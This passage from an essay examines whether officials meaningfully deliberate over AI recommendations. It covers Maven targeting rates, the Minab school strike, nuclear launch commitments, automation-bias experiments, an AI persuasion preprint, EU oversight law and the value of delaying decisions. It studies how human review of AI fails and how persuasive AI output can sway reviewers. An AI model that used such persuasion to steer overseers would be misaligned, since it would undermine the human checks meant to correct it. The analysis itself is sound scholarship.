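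The published strike counts are far lower. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace was between 300 and 500 a day, according to CSIS figures that Newsmax cites. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 after one month, and Manson said in early April that the total was more than 12,000. These totals average roughly 300 to 430 a day. The figure of 5,000 is therefore best read as one official's claim about how many targets the system can prepare, rather than a count of strikes.

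Even as a capacity, it allows a rough calculation of how much human attention each target could get. CSIS quotes an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 people that the United States used in its invasion of Iraq. If 20 people each review targets for twelve hours a day without a break, and only one person looks at each target, they have 864,000 seconds a day between them. Suppose every target then needs approval from one commander's post, which is staffed around the clock and so has 86,400 seconds a day.

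| Targets a day | Time per target with 20 reviewers | Time per target at the commander's post |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes 24 seconds | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 400 | 36 minutes | 3 minutes 36 seconds |

These times are upper limits, because staff also eat, talk and do other work. If two reviewers had to check each target independently, the times in the middle column would halve. At 5,000 targets a day, the commander could read a short summary but could hardly weigh the reasons. The cell would have had enough time for a serious review at the pace the war settled into, at least by this arithmetic.

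Going from 2,000 people to 20 probably cut human attention by much less than a hundredfold. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If that was true of the old cell, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 people doing it full time, so the cut was closer to threefold. This assumes the number of targets stays the same. If the 20 people prepare five times as many, each target gets a fifth of the attention.

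### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American air strikes hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Lack of time does not explain this strike, the deadliest known mistake of the war. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

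The school stood on land that a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had occupied until almost a decade earlier. American records still classified the site as military. Maven used that label and recommended the site as a target for the first day of the war, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, which cites Bloomberg's investigation. Planners worked on these targets before the war began, so they should have had time to check a recent photograph.

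David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the approval gave little protection if the approver saw only the outdated record. The error was in an intelligence assessment, and nobody corrected it during target selection. More time for the final decision would have helped only if someone had used it to question how the target was labeled.

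Minab involved a wrong output, so like Robodebt it cannot show what an accurate system would lack. But it is a reason not to assume that systems in this field are accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, gives another. It found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia had reduced harm, and reported that civilian harm increased. AI may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017. The early software was also poor. Manson reports that its labels flickered on and off and that analysts soon stopped using it. Today's version is certainly better at finding objects, but a better detector would still have detected a building in Minab and might not have identified it as a school.

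### Meaningful human control

A person who only approves what appears on a screen may lack the "meaningful human control" over weapons that Article 36, a British disarmament group, began to call for in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed three conditions for such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. And the weapon's design, its testing and the operators' training must make effective control possible.

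An artillery targeter whom Manson describes would probably fail the first two conditions. He was sceptical of the software at first, but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged the targets. (How common this is among people who review AI outputs is a separate matter.)

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in 2018. In their view, a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. Nobody has to consider each target, so an automatic weapon could meet these conditions even though it would fail a standard that requires a conscious decision about every attack. People who agree on the need for "meaningful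 human control" may therefore disagree about how much officials must deliberate.

This is one reason critics call the idea too vague to apply. It leaves open whether 17 seconds is enough and how much an operator must understand about the model. The United States has resisted the term in international talks, but its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no clearer. Manson calls it vague and says the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic over the use of Claude failed partly over the word "appropriate".

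A vague standard can still work. The law of war relies on "excessive" harm and civil courts rely on "reasonable" care, and such words gradually become more definite as judges apply them to cases that everyone can read. But armed forces keep most targeting decisions secret, so few public cases accumulate, and each government can decide privately that its own control is meaningful.

More specific limits would help. Manson describes American planning for a war at sea in which commanders would mark out an area of water, give civilian ships time to leave, and let less precise algorithms attack what remained. The person who marks out the area exercises real control, though this would be hard to do in a city. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

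States have not agreed on binding rules for lethal autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 a review conference in Geneva set up a two-year process to develop an instrument on these weapons, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. The Geneva conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a measure. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. A treaty might not cover Maven, since a person still orders each strike.

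### Who may launch nuclear weapons

Several governments have been more definite about nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia joined neither joint statement.

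The 2024 American and Chinese statement is narrower because it mentions only the decision. Suppose an AI system warns a president that 200 missiles are incoming and recommends an immediate response. The president would still decide, so this would satisfy the 2024 statement. Under the 2022 wording, a human would also have to be involved in producing the warning.

None of these commitments sets a minimum time for a leader to think. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. Officers must detect the missile and brief the president within that time, so he might have only a few minutes to decide. The commitments therefore cannot guarantee much official deliberation, even though they ensure that a person decides.

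A strong reason for human control over nuclear retaliation is that even an accurate warning does not settle what to do. Whether to kill millions of people in reply is a moral decision, and retaliation cannot stop the missiles already in the air. This is a stronger argument than the often-used example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly reported a missile warning as a false alarm in September 1983. The warning system was wrong in that case, so the example supports better warning systems as well as human judgment.

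In 2019 the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an automated nuclear response because new weapons could leave a president too little time to decide. A country with submarines that would survive an attack has more time, since it can wait and still retaliate. The time leaders have to decide therefore depends partly on the forces their country chose to build years earlier.

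### Moving the deliberation

If officials cannot deliberate properly during an attack, legislators could still debate the rules before anyone uses a system, and a committee or inspector with security clearance could examine cases afterwards. This proposal applies the authorisation claim to war and adds a review that does not depend on somebody complaining. It is sensible because secrecy is usually needed to protect particular facts, such as a target's location or a source's name, and seldom to protect the general rules.

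For example, a legislature could forbid planned strikes on a building unless someone has checked its records against imagery from the past 90 days. An enemy would learn very little from the rule. If officers had followed it properly, it would probably have saved the school in Minab. It would also slow some attacks, so legislators might reasonably allow an exception for a launcher about to fire.

The proposal works less well when legislators do not know what they are regulating. People involved with Maven said publicly in its early years that it had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson says she can trace the intention to use it for targeting back to the start. A legislature that had debated the public description would have approved a tool for sorting video. In 2026, *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency, quoted an American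 senator as saying she had no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting but needed to know for a fact. If the quotation is accurate, a member of the body meant to set the limits did not know a basic fact about the programme.

CSIS reports that Anthropic, a Pentagon contractor, refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Whichever side one sympathises with, a contract negotiation is arguably the wrong place to decide whether to allow these uses, because neither negotiator represented the public in the way a legislature does.

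A security-cleared committee could close part of this gap, because its members could learn what the programme does without publishing it. But citizens would have to trust a committee whose reasons they could not read, which is a weak form of public deliberation. The committee would also depend on the military for information, unless it had its own technical staff and direct access to the records. AI may help the committee get this information. Manson says people have told her the software could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, so a reviewer could see which label entered the system and who approved it.

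A review after a strike cannot undo it the way a court can return Pavel's €60, and no inquiry can help the children who died in Minab. A review can still lead to discipline for those responsible and compensation for families, and it can prevent the next mistake if it is done quickly. If reviewers had identified outdated records within a week, planners could have rechecked other sites on the list while the war was still going on.

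The inquiry began in March 2026. By October, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, but that advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was still under way. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon would still have considerable control over the timing, because the 30 days would not begin until it said the report was complete. A deadline counted from the date of the strike, with an interim report if necessary, would be harder to avoid.

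### When no human could respond

The case for removing official deliberation is strongest in defence against incoming weapons. A missile that appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away, flying just above the sea at 900 metres a second, would reach the ship in 30 seconds. If six arrived together, the crew would have five seconds for each, and someone who had to approve every shot would probably let one through. Ships therefore carry guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect, track and fire at missiles without further command once the crew has switched them to automatic.

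Many people who oppose autonomous weapons accept this for several reasons. The gun is aimed at an object with nobody on board, and destroying it prevents the harm, which nuclear retaliation cannot do. Officers also still deliberate, though about the situation rather than each shot. They can think carefully before they switch the gun to automatic, and should consider whether an attack is likely and whether aircraft are nearby. Pentagon policy exempts such defences from the senior review it requires for most autonomous weapons, provided that a person supervises them.

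Requiring a human decision for each shot can also lead to deaths without preventing mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had several minutes to decide for themselves whether to fire on an approaching aircraft. They mistook the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The safety of automated defence depends on how well it can tell a missile from an aeroplane. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq after its software classified the aircraft as a missile. Both crew members died. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, which made them responsible for the mistake even though they had too little time to correct it. Better identification and protected flight routes would have been more useful than a stricter rule about who could fire.

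The argument from speed does not apply to every weapon first built for defence. Manson describes Goalkeeper, an American drone that launches from a ship and was originally meant to protect it. Its developers later tried to adapt it to attack enemy targets. A commander who sends a drone to look for a target can usually wait, and whatever it finds may have people on board. A legislature that had approved the drone for protecting ships would therefore need to consider the new use separately.

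## Whether reviewing an AI's output counts as deliberation

Outside war, officials usually have more than a few seconds to decide, and governments often promise that a person will review an AI's recommendations. Marta's city could make that promise even though her official never opened her file. Human review satisfies the official-deliberation claim only if the reviewer weighs reasons.

### Signing, checking and deliberating

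An official who receives an AI's recommendation can sign it, check it or deliberate about it. Signing makes the recommendation official and requires no thought. Checking means comparing it with an existing standard, for example by adding up someone's payslips to confirm that the total is above an income limit. Deliberating means weighing reasons for and against a decision while being open to a different one.

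When a rule leaves nothing to weigh, as Marta's does, even the best caseworker could only check the sum. Allocating the hardship fund requires deliberation because there is too little money for every family that qualifies. An official who confirms every fact in the AI's ranking has not deliberated about it if he never asks whether a family with a sick child should come before one that faces eviction next week.

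In each case the family receives a letter with an official's name at the bottom, so outsiders need some other way to tell what he did.

### Conditions an outsider could observe

Nobody can see whether an official is thinking, but an agency's records can show whether he was in a position to. Five conditions seem necessary for deliberation:

- Time: the reviewer has long enough to read the material on which the decision depends and to consider an alternative.
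- Independent information: the reviewer sees evidence that the AI did not select or summarise, such as the original application or an interview.
- Competence: the reviewer knows the subject well enough to notice a bad recommendation, and knows where the system tends to fail.
- Power: the reviewer can depart from the output without special permission and without risking her targets or her career.
- Reasons: the reviewer writes down why the decision suits this case, whether or not she agrees with the AI.

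An auditor could test all of these conditions. Computer logs record which documents an official opened and for how long. If he can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, he has less power to depart from it in practice than the rules suggest. Failing one of the conditions is good evidence that he didn't deliberate, but meeting them all doesn't prove that he did, because he could leave a file open without reading it.

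An official who rarely disagrees with an AI may still be reviewing its recommendations carefully. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer would accept 97 of every 100 recommendations. To find out whether the official is reading the files, the agency could deliberately insert some wrong recommendations, count how many the official corrects, and stop the rest before they take effect. Researchers have studied reviewers this way, with discouraging results.

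### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A caseworker with a quota has a similar reason to accept an AI's recommendation.

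Experts miss many errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors in a study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and omissions that researchers had planted in AI-drafted patient messages. In a test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's assessments of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. The experts often seemed to recognise a bad assessment without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

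At these rates, reviewing a very accurate AI would do more harm than good. Suppose officials reviewed 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and reversed every one they disagreed with. If the AI was wrong in 20 cases, they would correct about 9 mistakes and introduce 98. Review would reduce the total only if the AI was wrong in more than about 19% of cases. (Real reviewers don't reverse everything they doubt, and housing officials may do better or worse than experts on teaching.)

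Training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. In the trials used to measure automation bias, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public.

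Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the public, who did barely better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The difference may therefore reflect knowledge of the subject more than knowledge of AI.

Automation bias isn't inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found evidence of it and four that did not. Many of the nine studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care, for unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own field, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The doctors' results show that expertise doesn't always prevent the bias, but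 experiments with online workers probably exaggerate how careless caseworkers would be.

Reviewers may get worse at catching an AI's mistakes as the AI improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is partly rational, since an official who has checked 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. If the accuracy assumption is true, an agency's system will be the kind people find hardest to review attentively.

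### Whether people and AI decide better together

Reviewers could miss many errors and still improve decisions overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. They yielded 370 effect sizes, which express a difference in performance relative to how much performance varies. If test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of −0.23 would be a loss of 2.3 points.

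People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, and how much worse depended on the circumstances.

| Experiments | Effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
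| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

In two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working with an AI were more accurate than the AI alone only when they were better at the task than the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

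The hypothetical parole panel, whose review made an accurate AI's output less accurate, is therefore realistic. This is a problem for anyone who defends review mainly as a way to prevent mistakes, because review tends to add mistakes when the AI is better than the people reviewing it. Review helps most when the people are better, but the accuracy assumption is false in those cases.

The average may not apply to a particular agency, because results varied greatly between experiments. The AI systems were also older than those governments now use. More than 95% of the combinations had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against the most common way of organising review, but it provides much less evidence about alternatives.

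It also gives little support to the idea that officials will review outputs better if the AI explains them. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

### When the AI argues for its answer

Newer systems built on language models can generate a long argument for a recommendation, rather than just a short explanation, and a reply to every doubt an official raises. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after exchanging messages with a human or AI persuader. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. These debaters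 shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

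The participants were members of the public discussing policy, whereas an official reviewing a file has different knowledge and duties. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, so experienced officials might be harder to persuade. But the lead fell only from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

The more persuasive an AI is, the more an official reviewing its recommendations needs independent information. If she reads only the AI's case for refusing a family, she might spend an hour on it and write down excellent reasons, all of which the AI selected. That would not hurt the family if the recommendation was right, but if it was wrong, the AI's persuasiveness would make the mistake harder to notice. The agency could limit the length of recommendations and require her to read the family's own statement first.

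### Blame without control

Review can also provide someone to blame. Susienka quotes the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, an operator who takes the blame for a failure he could hardly control protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

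In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the system's emergency braking whenever the computer was in control, and relied on a safety operator to intervene. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame. But her job was to watch a machine that drove adequately nearly all the time, and research on automation bias suggests many people would do that job badly.

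If Marta's refusal had been wrong, the city could have pointed to the official's signature in the same way. Whether that would be fair depends on his working conditions. He deserves much of the blame if he had time to read the file and chose not to, but most of it belongs to his manager if he was given forty files to finish before five o'clock. An agency that wants him to answer for a decision has to give him the means to make it. Otherwise, the agency can use his signature to avoid blame without his review helping Marta.

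### What the law requires of reviewers

Many governments rely on human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, others stress that officials may override the machine, and others require review to be "meaningful". Green finds that most research gives no reason to think people can reliably do what these policies require. He argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by promising that a human will check it.

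One obstacle is workload. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that the people who oversee algorithms have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A less obvious obstacle is that a person who is supposed to correct an algorithm's bias may add to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people judged pretrial cases with and without a risk score. In some conditions, seeing the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

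European law has moved somewhat beyond a test of whether a human was involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive, keeps the right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It allows exceptions, for instance when a law authorises such decisions and includes suitable safeguards. Read literally, the right is easy to avoid, because an agency could have an official sign the decision and then say it was no longer solely automated.

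The EU Court of Justice made this question harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

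The same reasoning would probably apply to Marta's official, who signs whatever the system recommends, but it would not force the city to make him read the files. A legislature could instead authorise automated refusals and give applicants safeguards, such as a right to human review on request. Article 22 therefore fits the authorisation and contestation claims better than the official-deliberation claim. The ruling also leaves open the difficult case of an official who studies every file and agrees with an accurate AI 97% of the time. From the results alone, he may look like an official who draws strongly on its output.

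Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

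These provisions cover a reviewer's competence and power quite well, but they set no minimum time for a decision and do not require the reviewer to record reasons for agreeing with the AI. An official who is aware of automation bias could still have too many files to review each one carefully. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

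Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The agency could then use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. This is a form of the authorisation claim. It is attractive because an agency would have to test its reviewers before relying on them, so a city could not assume that officials will read the files.

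### What people accept

A government might keep a human reviewer for the sake of public trust, even if the reviewer did little to improve decisions. Experiments on perceived legitimacy suggest that people care whether a human decides. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the proceedings before a human judge as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and its decisions were easy to interpret.

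Participants' preference for human judges seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether a judge could understand the parties' point of view. If so, some of the preference might disappear once people believed AI judges were more accurate. This would not refute Susienka's argument that respect requires a person to bear the weight of a grave decision, but that argument would not explain most of these participants' objections.

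Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that trust in government can rise while people's sense of control falls. They gave 1,201 people in Britain short descriptions of how officials or AI handled taxes, welfare claims and bail. Describing the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points. When a description added that the state might become dependent on AI, 81.6% of people felt a loss of control, compared with 45.4% when humans did the work.

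People naturally worry about a risk they have just read about, and the descriptions were hypothetical. The result about benefits is more interesting because a government that introduced a successful system and asked citizens only about trust would conclude that they were content, even though they felt they had less say than before.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied "losers' consent", people's willingness to accept a decision as fair when it goes against them. They asked 181 Americans to vote on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage. Some participants then explored a display of other people's predicted views and listened to recordings of their experiences. Everyone then saw a result that opposed their own position. Those who had used the display trusted the decision 0.71 standard deviations more and said they understood it better.

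But the researchers had fixed the result in advance. Supporters of the higher wage saw a set of people who mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a set who mostly supported it. This was a reasonable way to study disappointed voters, but it also shows how far perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. The display increased people's trust in a vote that had no effect on the outcome. One participant who had not seen the display suspected that the process was "rigged", and was closer to the truth than those who trusted it. Fulay and colleagues also did not compare this process with one run by humans, so they cannot say whether AI made losing easier or harder to accept.

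Findings like these can help predict whether people will comply with a decision, appeal against it or vote out the government responsible. They can also show which features of a procedure matter to people, and philosophers should take people's reactions seriously as a sign that something may be wrong. But the findings cannot show that a government has the right to decide in a certain way.

### Better review

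Defenders of official deliberation can reply that poor review should be improved rather than abandoned. Few people would abolish criminal trials because some judges were inattentive. The experiments mostly tested people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own, often with little time or incentive to disagree, so a well-designed process might do much better.

Officials could record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This at least ensures that they consider the case, and it leaves a record that others can compare with the final decision. But it doesn't make the final decision independent of the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Their final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. If an expert first said 40% and the AI said 60%,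 the final answer would be about 48%.

Taking advice into account can be sensible, since the average of two estimates is often better than either. Worryingly, though, the AI influenced the experts whether its advice would improve their answers or make them worse. An official who records her judgment before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two, but she may still abandon her judgment when it is right.

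An agency could therefore keep the two answers apart and send disagreements to a second official, who would not know which answer came from the AI. With the error rates of the parole example, 5% for the AI and 15% for people, the AI and the first official would disagree in 185 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases if their mistakes were independent. If the second official was right in 85% of those cases, there would be about 35 mistakes in total, fewer than the 50 the AI would make alone. People would have deliberated on every case without making the results worse. In practice, the second official would probably struggle with the same cases as the first, so the gain would be smaller and might vanish.

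This design also saves no labour, because an official still has to decide every case from the beginning. A government that bought the AI to save money is unlikely to use it this way for 20,000 benefit applications a year, though it might for a few hundred decisions on taking children into care.

*Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, by La Rosa and Beretta, describes several kinds of deliberate "friction" that make it harder to accept an AI's output without thinking. A system can offer several answers with its confidence in each, or decline to answer when a case is too hard. Two systems can present arguments for opposite answers. A system can also wait until the official asks for help, or show her similar past cases. La Rosa and Beretta warn that such measures can fail under time pressure, frustrate people and lose their effect as people get used to them.

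The more promising approach may be to have people review fewer decisions and spend longer on each. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better, although the few experiments that tried this are too small to show that it works. Suppose Marta's official has forty files and six minutes for each. If thirty of them require only comparing income with a limit, the council could authorise the software to decide those, have auditors test a sample, and let anyone who disagrees ask for a human decision. The official would then have 24 minutes for each of the remaining ten, which is long enough to read a file and think about it. Marta's letter would not carry his name, and would say that software had applied the rule.

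## Reasons for delaying automated high-stakes decisions

An official can spend 24 minutes on a file instead of six only if the decision can wait. Software can decide in less than a second, so an agency that uses it has to choose how long a decision should take, and may do so without noticing. Susser (2022) argues in *Decision Time* that most writing on automated decisions has overlooked this choice because it concentrates on data, accuracy and fairness. He objects to treating speed as neutral or obviously good, though he does not think it is always bad.

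Susser distinguishes four aspects of speed. Duration is how long it takes to reach a judgment. Timing is when the judgment comes relative to the conduct it concerns. For example, a breathalyser built into a car stops a drunk driver before he sets off, while a police officer stops him on the road. Frequency is how often a system judges the same person. Lived time is how people experience the other three, including whether they have enough time to understand a decision and object to it.

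Duration matters because conduct takes time too, and the information needed to judge it may not exist yet. Susser imagines a social media post that reads, "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" Software that judged it at once would probably delete it. Later posts might reveal that the writer was talking to a friend who had lured him to a surprise party. A faster computer would not have helped, because nobody had written those posts yet. (Waiting doesn't always help either, since friends often leave their jokes unexplained.)

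How often an agency checks matters most when it is assessing a person and not just checking whether they broke a rule. A speed camera that checks more often is more precise. But a lender's view of a borrower used to develop over months. If software revises it after every purchase, the borrower has little time to notice a mistake and make up for it. Similarly, if the housing agency checked incomes every night instead of every quarter, a week of overtime in December could end a family's rent support, even though its income for the quarter was under the limit. Both calculations would be accurate, so the council would have to decide which period was fair.

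### Slow laws and speedy trials

Constitutions already require different speeds for different decisions. The United States guarantees criminal defendants a speedy trial because they may be waiting in jail and trials use public money, even though a longer trial might produce more evidence. Legislatures are designed to be slow. Susser cites the authorisation for military force that Congress passed days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of what can happen when they act quickly. More than twenty years later, it still gave presidents very wide powers to fight abroad.

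It is reasonable to accept delay more readily in lawmaking than in trials, because a delayed trial harms a particular person who cannot avoid it, while a hasty law may bind everyone for decades. Software that helps lawyers search documents faster is therefore easier to welcome than software that helps a parliament pass laws with less debate.

According to the website Rhuthmos, a 2004 book by the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that the increasing pace of social and economic life upsets this arrangement, because the executive was meant to act quickly and legislatures and courts were meant to be more deliberate. Susser adds Scheuerman's explanation that people in a hurry care less about planning for the future than about managing the present, which they expect the executive to do well, so power moves towards the executive. Scheuerman returns to the same worry in *Time and the Separation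 of Powers* (2024). His earlier article, *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, argued that rapid change also favours less democratic ways of adapting a constitution over reforms that need wide public participation.

AI could have a similar effect on ordinary laws. A ministry might change overnight how its software interprets "exceptional hardship" for every family in the country, while amending the statute would take a year. A minister who wanted a quick result would prefer the software update.

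The general theory has limited support. Van Kersbergen writes in a research proposal, *SLOMODEMO proposal*, that theories of social acceleration lack causal and empirical precision. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, objects that governments sometimes regulate fast-moving things such as private investment well and handle slow ones such as global warming badly. Politicians can also influence how urgent a problem seems. These points are good reasons to doubt that speed always moves power to the executive. The software update problem is narrower. It arises only because one procedure is much quicker than the other, and a legislature could remove that advantage by requiring notice before an update takes effect.

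### Five uses for two weeks

Suppose the housing agency's AI recommends evicting a tenant called Tomas from a city-owned flat because he is four months behind with his rent. The software could issue the order at once, but the city makes it wait two weeks. The wait might be useful for any of five reasons:

- An official might catch an error, such as rent that the bank credited to the wrong account.
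- The city keeps its options open. It can't return the flat to Tomas once another family has moved in, and within two weeks it may learn whether he got the job he applied for.
- Context might arrive. The missed payments will look different once Tomas has kept or broken the repayment plan he signed last week.
- Tomas can contest the eviction while he still has a home.
- The panel responsible for evictions has time to consider this one and adopt it as its own decision, or refuse to.

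These reasons can all apply to the same case, but they depend on different things. If the accuracy assumption is true, some of them become much weaker.

### Catching errors

The value of catching errors is the easiest to calculate. Let e be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, and d the share of wrong decisions that review catches. L is the loss from a wrong decision that takes effect, and C is the cost of delaying one decision. Reviewers also make mistakes, so let f be the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, and B the benefit lost each time they do. Delay is worthwhile when

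e × d × L > C + (1 − e) × f × B.

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents, and the right side is the loss from waiting plus the expected harm reviewers cause.

Suppose review catches half of all errors (d = 0.5) and overturns 1% of correct decisions (f = 0.01). A wrong decision costs €1,000, waiting costs €5, and losing a correct decision costs €100. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, review prevents an expected loss of €10 per case and costs €5.98, so delay is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, review prevents an expected loss of €5 and costs €5.99, so delay isn't worthwhile. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 1.2%.

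If the error rate is 1%, ten of every 1,000 people would receive a wrong decision. When all 1,000 wait for review, reviewers correct five of those errors but also overturn about ten correct decisions.

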